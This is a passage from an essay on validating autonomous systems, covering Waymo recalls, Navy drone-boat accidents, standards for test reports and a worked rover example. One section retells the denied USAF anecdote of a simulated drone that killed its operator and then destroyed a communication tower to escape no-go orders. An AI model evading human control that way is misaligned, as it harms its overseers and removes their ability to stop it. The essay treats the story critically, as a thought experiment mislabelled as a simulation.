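Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the second wave consisted of eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one of them, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101. On 6 November another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it would have been little help if the police were slowing traffic anywhere else.

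California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

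#### A police officer out of sight

A second recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo's cars apparently did not store an officer's instruction in memory, although several ordinary cars do this with traffic signs.

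Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. For the four months before that, it ran a risk it knew about. It may have judged the risk small, since few junctions have an officer and even fewer also have a truck passing at the wrong moment. This is the closest case to a known and accepted failure, although it was known and accepted only after the crash.

### Drone boats in US Navy tests

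The failures at sea happened in Navy tests before routine service, but they show what can happen when separately developed machines and crews first work together. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. A second boat, from a rival manufacturer, ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went overboard.

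A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Reuters does not say which situations the boats had handled in earlier trials, so it is unclear from its account whether testers had skipped the situations that led to the accidents or had tried them and, by chance, seen no failure.

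Testers running a single boat would have recorded the stall as harmless. The towing accident would have been dangerous even without autonomy. Preventing it required a checklist or a physical lock, rather than better driving software, to keep the engines from starting while the boat was under tow.

### Which kinds of failure recur

The table gives the most likely reading of each case. Apart from the causes that the filings state, these are judgements.

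| Failure | Most likely explanation | A test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Familiar situation, new interaction between two features | Rerun school-bus tests on every release, until the bus's stop arm retracts |
| School buses after the fix | Validation did not predict behaviour on the road | Recreate real violations that the developers have not seen |
| Flooded road | Known hazard, response too weak | Flood a test track and require a full stop |
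| Closed lanes, spring 2026 | Unfamiliar layouts and conflicting priorities | Vary signs and cones, with a second hazard nearby |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Known failure, fix too narrow | Use closures that the developers did not tune on |
| Hidden police officer | Untested combination | Drive a van between the car and the officer |
| Police holding back traffic | Probably an untested situation | Stage it with patrol cars on a closed road |
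| Drone boats | Parts from several suppliers, plus procedure | Run boats together, and rehearse towing and recovery |

More of these cases came from interactions than from exotic situations. A stopped school bus, a police officer and a row of cones are ordinary things that any tester would list. Problems arose when one of them coincided with something else, such as another hazard or a passing truck. A list of 50 such elements gives 1,225 pairs, which a simulator can run in a day, and 19,600 groups of three. Testing every pair might well have caught the case of the hidden officer, if the simulator modelled what the car could see and the test did not end too soon.

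Pairing the listed elements cannot test an element that is missing from the list. A rolling police block may have been one such element. CBS News also mentions Waymo cars shutting down during a power cut in San Francisco. A track test with one car would have recorded a safe stop, but many cars stopping at once can block a neighbourhood.

A collision monitor would not have prevented most of these failures either. Waymo said in its school-bus filing that the sensors and software for avoiding people and vehicles still worked fully while the cars drove past. Nothing was in the way, so a monitor that checks for imminent collisions would not have intervened. The missing limit was a legal rule that protects children before they step into the road.

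### Why a good average and a new failure are both informative

The 82% figure and the freeway incidents are not evidence against each other. The comparison counts crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes, so the incidents did not affect the percentage.

The average still helps put the incidents in proportion. There were 13 entries in the spring and at least 11 in the autumn. If one in ten had ended in a serious injury, the cars would have had five or six serious crashes instead of the three on record, compared with about 58 for human drivers. This check is rough because the 58 excludes freeways, but the cars' average would still have been much better than that of human drivers. A city deciding whether to allow the cars on ordinary streets has good reason to give the average a lot of weight.

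Even 271 million miles can be a small sample for a particular rare situation, though. If a car meets some combination of events once in 10 million miles, the whole record contains about 27 encounters. If all of them went well, the failure rate in that situation could still be more than 10%, and the software has changed many times over those miles. We can therefore learn much more about that situation from one failure than from a long record of driving elsewhere, particularly when the cause is a rule that every car in the fleet shares.

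The risk also falls on different people. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but that does little to protect a road worker behind a row of cones. California's regulator acted on the danger to road workers and let the service on surface streets continue, which seems a sensible way to use both kinds of evidence.

Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to the state's freeways. Meanwhile, it is continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel who can take over, so the car can encounter real closures at much lower risk.

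## What should a report of a validation contain?

Readers of a validation report need to know first whether the test took place, and then what the team tested, how often, under which conditions and with what result. Waymo's recall filings leave out the company's earlier tests, so outsiders have to guess which situations it had tried.

### The drone that turned on its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone attacked its own operator. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the drone had learned that destroying missile sites earned points, but a human gave the final go or no-go. Because no-go orders meant fewer points, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the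 orders.

The story spread widely online. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken about a thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) adds that the idea reportedly came from outside the military. Full Fact could not establish who had devised it or verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run.

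Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see this. He may be right. A thought experiment can show that a failure is conceivable, which is reason enough to list it as a hazard. But it has no software version, failure rate or runs to inspect, and people who hear about "a simulation" assume that all three exist. Stating that the work was a thought experiment would have prevented the confusion.

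That July, the Air Force did test a drone that had orders to break the rules. According to Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida gave a small uncrewed aircraft, the Osprey MK III, a route that crossed the boundary of its permitted airspace. The aircraft carried TACE, the watchdog-equipped test system that Lutz and colleagues had flown earlier in California. Each time the aircraft came close to the boundary, the watchdog switched off the autonomy software and sent the aircraft to a preset point. The team made five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours.

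This account is much better than an anecdote, but it omits how often the aircraft approached the boundary, how close it came and whether the watchdog ever intervened needlessly. It also attributes the right decision to the aircraft's AI. The watchdog is separate software that sits between the autonomy software and the aircraft, so the flights tested whether the watchdog could overrule a controller with a bad route and provide no evidence that an AI would choose to obey. Readers who don't know which part was being tested could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

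### What existing documents require

Several official documents cover part of what a validation report should contain. The most detailed ones tend to be voluntary, and none requires everything a reader needs.

| Document | Who has to follow it | Simulation | Physical trials | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department guidebook, September 2025 | Nobody | Detailed advice | Detailed advice | Advice without a pass mark |
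| Defense Department Instruction 5000.61 | The whole department | Checks and approval for each use | Only as data for the checks | Not its subject |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Developers of autonomous weapons for the department | Use where feasible when retesting | Realistic trials | Repeated cyber tests |
| NASA-STD-7009B, March 2024 | NASA projects | Main subject | Only as data for comparison | Not its subject |
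| UN guidelines on validating automated driving | Nobody directly | Comparison with physical tests | Track and road tests | Mostly left to separate rules |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Makers seeking EU approval for fully automated vehicles | Proof that the tools are credible | Track and road tests | Mostly left to separate rules |
| ASTM F3269, 2021 edition | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract requires it | No detailed method | No set number | Not its main subject |
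| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract requires it | Evidence for a safety case | Evidence for a safety case | Part of the safety case |
| Class-society rules for autonomous ships | Owners who want the society's approval | Accepted alongside sea trials | Sea trials | Mostly left to separate rules |

The Department of Defense says its guidebook is not a directive, but the guidebook summarises two binding documents. Under Instruction 5000.61, every simulation that supports a decision in the department needs accreditation, an official judgement that it is good enough for a specific use. A driving simulator accredited for testing route planning would need a new judgement before anyone used it to study camera failures. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. When developers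 later change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states. A test result therefore applies to one version of a system, which the report has to identify.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has 43 mandatory requirements, which projects can adapt to the level of risk, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the company Validas. Assessors grade a simulation's credibility from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A 4 for validation requires all of the simulation's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system. According to ESRD, an engineering software company, the standard separates an assessment of the simulation's capability from an assessment of the results obtained with it. This distinction is useful because a team can misuse a good simulator. Each project defines its own acceptance criteria,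 subject to approval by a NASA technical authority. A claim that a simulator complies with the standard is therefore less informative than the simulator's grades.

In an earlier edition, NASA required teams to document whatever they had done and to include, "if nothing was done a clear statement to that effect". This rule is worth adopting for every kind of test. If a report doesn't mention needless interventions, readers cannot tell whether there were none or whether nobody counted them, and one sentence in the report would make this clear.

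For road vehicles, the UN guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared, as Lambertenghi and colleagues explain. The EU regulation requires a credibility assessment from manufacturers that use simulation to gain approval. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, has its own protocol for virtual tests, which combines checks of the simulation model with physical verification. Because the protocol allows idealised perception within a set procedure, complying with it is not evidence that a car's cameras and software detect pedestrians reliably.

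ASTM F3269, the standard that deals most directly with safety architectures, describes the parts of a runtime-assurance system and how to determine the limits that the monitor enforces. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. Singh and colleagues would expect that evidence to include records from runtime monitors. Neither standard sets the number of trials needed to show that a system is safe enough, which is sensible because the right number depends heavily on the claim.

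Every report should name the edition of the rules its team followed. Class societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Insurers and governments usually expect a ship to have a society's approval, which gives the rules practical force. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. UN members planned to vote on a binding regulation for automated driving in June 2026. Anyone who relies on the code or the regulation should check the text as adopted.

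None of these documents provides a dedicated common format for paired results from simulation and reality, and Singh and colleagues found none when they compared a similar set of standards and laws. A team that wants to publish its counts of false confidence and false alarms therefore has to devise its own format.

### Proposals from research

Lambertenghi and colleagues want teams to report the six components of a test separately. They classify each component twice, once for the test and once for the reference that the team compares it with. Suppose a team simulates a rover among virtual pedestrians and checks the results by driving a real rover among the same virtual pedestrians. The comparison can reveal errors in the simulated brakes, but not in the way the pedestrians walk, because both tests would share any such error. Readers can spot this limitation only if the report classifies the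 components of both tests.

They also recommend naming the decision that a result is meant to support. A simulator that makes every stopping distance 10% too short may still identify the better of two braking systems, but it could also pass a vehicle that would hit something in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a verdict unresolved if a plausible error in the simulator could change it. For example, if a rover stops 15 cm short of an obstacle in simulation, and the simulator's stopping distances have been wrong by up to 20 cm, the rover has neither passed nor failed.

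#### The evidence package

*AI Sandboxes*, by Singh and colleagues, proposes a package of six kinds of record, covering the scenarios, the hardware and software platform, what happened during each run, the independent measurements used to judge it, any faults or attacks, and who approved the test and its conclusions. Leaving one out can make a result misleading. For instance, without a record of the platform, a change in the computer's task scheduling can look like an improvement in the controller.

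Under the paper's weakest-link rule, the team grades each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim gets the lowest grade of any evidence it needs:

$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\min_{d\in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

Here $D$ is the claim, $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of kinds of evidence that the argument for it needs, and $e(d)$ is the grade of each kind. In one worked example, driving software does well in the CARLA simulator, and someone concludes that it is safe in cities. The team controlled the scenarios well, but the claim about cities is weak because they never measured the timing on the car's own hardware or compared the results with real driving. Another million simulated runs would not strengthen it, because they would provide neither the timing measurements nor the comparison. A narrower claim, that the software handled the recorded scenarios in the simulator, can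 still be strong.

A report on a safety architecture needs evidence about the monitor and the fallback. It can omit evidence about the primary controller's perception only if the safety argument does not depend on that perception. If the controller and the monitor use the same camera, the argument still depends on it.

The rule is a useful check on overstatement, but it has limits that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The grades are judgements, and Singh and colleagues assigned all of them in their own comparison of test platforms. A strong grade is not a probability of safety, and strong grades throughout do not prove that the parts work together. A team could also raise its score by leaving an inconvenient item out of $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but only a reader who knows the subject would notice the omission.

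#### Good practice in robot experiments

Experimenters can prevent many misleading results by writing down, before the first run, how many trials they will do, what counts as a failure and when they will stop. Singh and colleagues recommend registering a protocol of this kind in advance to guard against selective reporting.

A report should include every trial, even those run before the team restarted its count of passes. Suppose a rover fails 10% of its trials, and the team restarts its count after every failure without fixing anything. The team will need about 226 trials on average, including about 23 failures, to get 30 passes in a row. If it reports only those 30, readers will calculate that a failure rate of 10% is unlikely. Restarting is legitimate after a real change to the software, but readers still need the earlier runs to see what the team changed and why.

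The order of the trials matters too. If a team tests the rival system all morning and its own all afternoon, a difference in the results may come from the light, motor temperature or the operators' growing skill. Running the two systems in random order spreads these effects evenly between them. Whoever judges a result, such as whether a stop was necessary, should not know which system was driving.

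A team should also publish counts, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many trials the team ran. A 90% success rate could mean 9 successes in 10 trials or 900 in 1,000, and the larger test gives a far more precise estimate of the true rate.

### One list, filled in

The table combines these proposals into one list and applies it to an invented test. A neural network steers a small delivery rover using camera images. A monitor checks the path ahead with a laser scanner, and the fallback is a full stop. In the trials, a foam dummy on a rail crosses in front of the rover. The team announces that the rover passed all 30 trials.

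| Item | The invented rover test |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The rover stops before it touches a person-sized dummy crossing its path |
| Operating conditions | One dry, level indoor floor, steady light, speeds up to 1.5 m/s |
| Decision it supports | Whether to begin supervised trials outdoors |
| Versions tested | One rover, with the software, network and monitor settings frozen before the first run |
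| Real and simulated parts | Physical trials: everything real, on the rover's own computer. Simulated runs: real control software on a workstation, everything else simulated |
| How the team chose the trials | Three speeds and five crossing points, each combination twice, slowest first |
| All runs | 34 started: 30 passed, 4 aborted and repeated |
| Reasons for aborting | Two lost radio links before the dummy moved, one lost recording, one emergency stop by an operator |
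| Baseline and who tuned it | A rule that stops for anything within 1.5 m: 9 of 10 passed. The team spent an afternoon tuning it and six weeks tuning the architecture |
| Missed interventions | One: the monitor should have braked 1 m from the dummy but had not reacted at 0.7 m, when the operator stopped the rover |
| Needless interventions | Nine in two hours of driving with nothing in the way |
| Uncertainty | A failure rate of up to 14%, or 18% if the lost run was a failure |
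| Adversary's knowledge and budget | A script by the monitor's designer that deletes 20% of scanner points at random, without adapting to the monitor, in 500 simulated runs |
| Evidence that the simulator fits this use | Stopping distances within 10 cm of 20 real stops. Nobody checked how the scanner responds to dark cloth |
| Status | Stopping: physically tested. Emergency-stop relay: bench-tested. Response to lost scanner points: simulated. Automatic restart: designed. Nothing in operation |

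The announcement is literally true, since the team repeated every aborted run and all the repeats passed. But the operator stopped one of the aborted runs because the rover was failing, so that run counts as a failure. The two that ended before the dummy moved can be left out, because the rover's response could not have influenced the decision to stop them. The rover therefore passed 30 of the 31 runs with a known outcome.

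With no failures in 30 trials, the simple formula would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at just under 10%. With one failure in 31 trials, the limit is 14%. The operators remember the unrecorded run as a normal stop, but nobody can check this. If it was a failure, the limit rises to 18%. Publishing both the 14% and 18% figures is better than choosing one. The team had to add four lines to its log to make this calculation possible.

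The emergency stop also produced the test's most important finding. In that run the dummy wore a black coat, which reflects little laser light, while in all the others, including the repeat, it wore a light one. The 30 passes therefore provide no evidence about dark clothing. The simulator cannot provide any either, because it returns a clean echo from every surface, so the team's 5,000 ordinary simulations without a collision could not have revealed a problem with dark coats. One run is too few to show that the coat was the cause, but it is a good reason to test dark coats before anything else.

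A report should also give the number of needless interventions, because they could tempt an operator to turn the monitor off. The rover stopped needlessly about once every 13 minutes. According to Sandboxx, fighter pilots irritated by needless pull-ups switched off the F-16's ground-collision system, which slowed its introduction.

The comparison with the baseline does not show that the architecture is better than the simple rule. If the two were equally good, the rule would still do at least this much worse about 43% of the time. The team also spent far longer tuning its own system. A larger comparison might show a real advantage.

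#### Rewriting the conclusion

Suppose the team's first draft ends like this:

> Our safety architecture prevents collisions with pedestrians and withstands sensor attacks, as 30 successful hardware trials and 5,000 simulations confirm.

The data support something narrower:

> On a dry indoor floor at up to 1.5 m/s, one rover stopped short of a moving dummy in 30 of 31 runs with a known outcome. An operator had to stop it in the other run, the only one in which the dummy wore black. If the runs were independent, these results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. We found no clear advantage over a simple distance rule. In simulation, the rover tolerated the random loss of 20% of its scanner points. We have not tested it against an attacker.

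The revised version replaces "pedestrians" with "a dummy" because the team tested no other kind of moving obstacle. It omits "withstands sensor attacks" because deleting points at random is a sensor fault, which ranks among the weakest adversaries; an attacker would delete the points that matter. It also no longer presents the simulations as confirming the hardware trials, because the two tests have different weaknesses.

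The weakest-link rule leads to the same result. The evidence about timing and braking might be strong, but the evidence about dark clothing is weak and there is none from a pavement, so the claim that the rover is safe among people on pavements gets the grade "absent". The evidence may still be good enough for the team to decide whether to begin outdoor trials with a person ready to stop the rover.

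### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Filling in such a list takes an afternoon if the team kept good records, but producing the information takes much more work. A fair baseline needs weeks of tuning, and evidence that the simulator fits its use needs real stops to compare with the simulated ones. Demanding all this of a student project would be unreasonable. Singh and colleagues accept that a low-stakes claim can rest on a cruder model, and NASA's standard also allows for the level of risk. A small team can easily write "not counted" or "no baseline" and narrow its claim to match.

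The risk to a team's reputation is harder to deal with. A team that reports 34 runs and a failure looks worse than one that reports 30 successes from an equally flawed rover, so few teams will report this fully by choice. Journals, funders and customers would have to ask every team for the same list, or at least for the complete count of runs, which is the easiest item to leave out and the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct.

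Companies and armed forces also have reasons to keep some details secret. An attack script could help a real attacker, and developers could tune their systems to published test scenarios. Singh and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. But most items on the list, such as the number of aborted runs and the rate of needless stops, reveal little of use to a competitor or an attacker. Teams can publish those items and show the scripts and logs to an independent reviewer in confidence.

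A team can also publish a hash of its sealed files, a short code computed from their contents that comes out different if anyone alters them. The reviewer can then confirm that the logs are the originals. A hash cannot show that the logs are complete, because a team could leave out a bad run before computing the hash. To make such omissions detectable, the rover's software could number each run when it starts, so that a deleted run leaves a gap.

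Some material is missing for reasons other than secrecy. Among the minority of reality-gap studies that reported releasing any material, Lambertenghi and colleagues found one whose link to its code no longer works and four that described data as available without a confirmed release. An archive with a permanent address would easily have prevented the broken link.

The most serious objection is that reporting can become box-ticking. A team can complete every row honestly and still have tested the wrong thing, and a long report can impress people who never look at the data. Singh and colleagues warn of paperwork that substitutes for technical validation, and note that an honest but biased interpretation can pass every check on the integrity of the records. For example, the rover team could have sincerely recorded the emergency stop as "operator error".

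The best protection is to have someone outside the team use the records. A reviewer could recalculate the headline figure from the list of runs, then pick an aborted run and replay it. In the rover's case, this would reveal the black coat within an hour or so. Reviewers should also be free to reject a report even if every row is complete, or teams will treat filling in the form as the goal.

It is still unclear whether such lists improve decisions. The worked examples in *AI Sandboxes* are illustrations and contain no new experimental results. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing the rover team's announcement to one group of safety engineers and the completed table to another, then counting how many in each group would let the rover outdoors.
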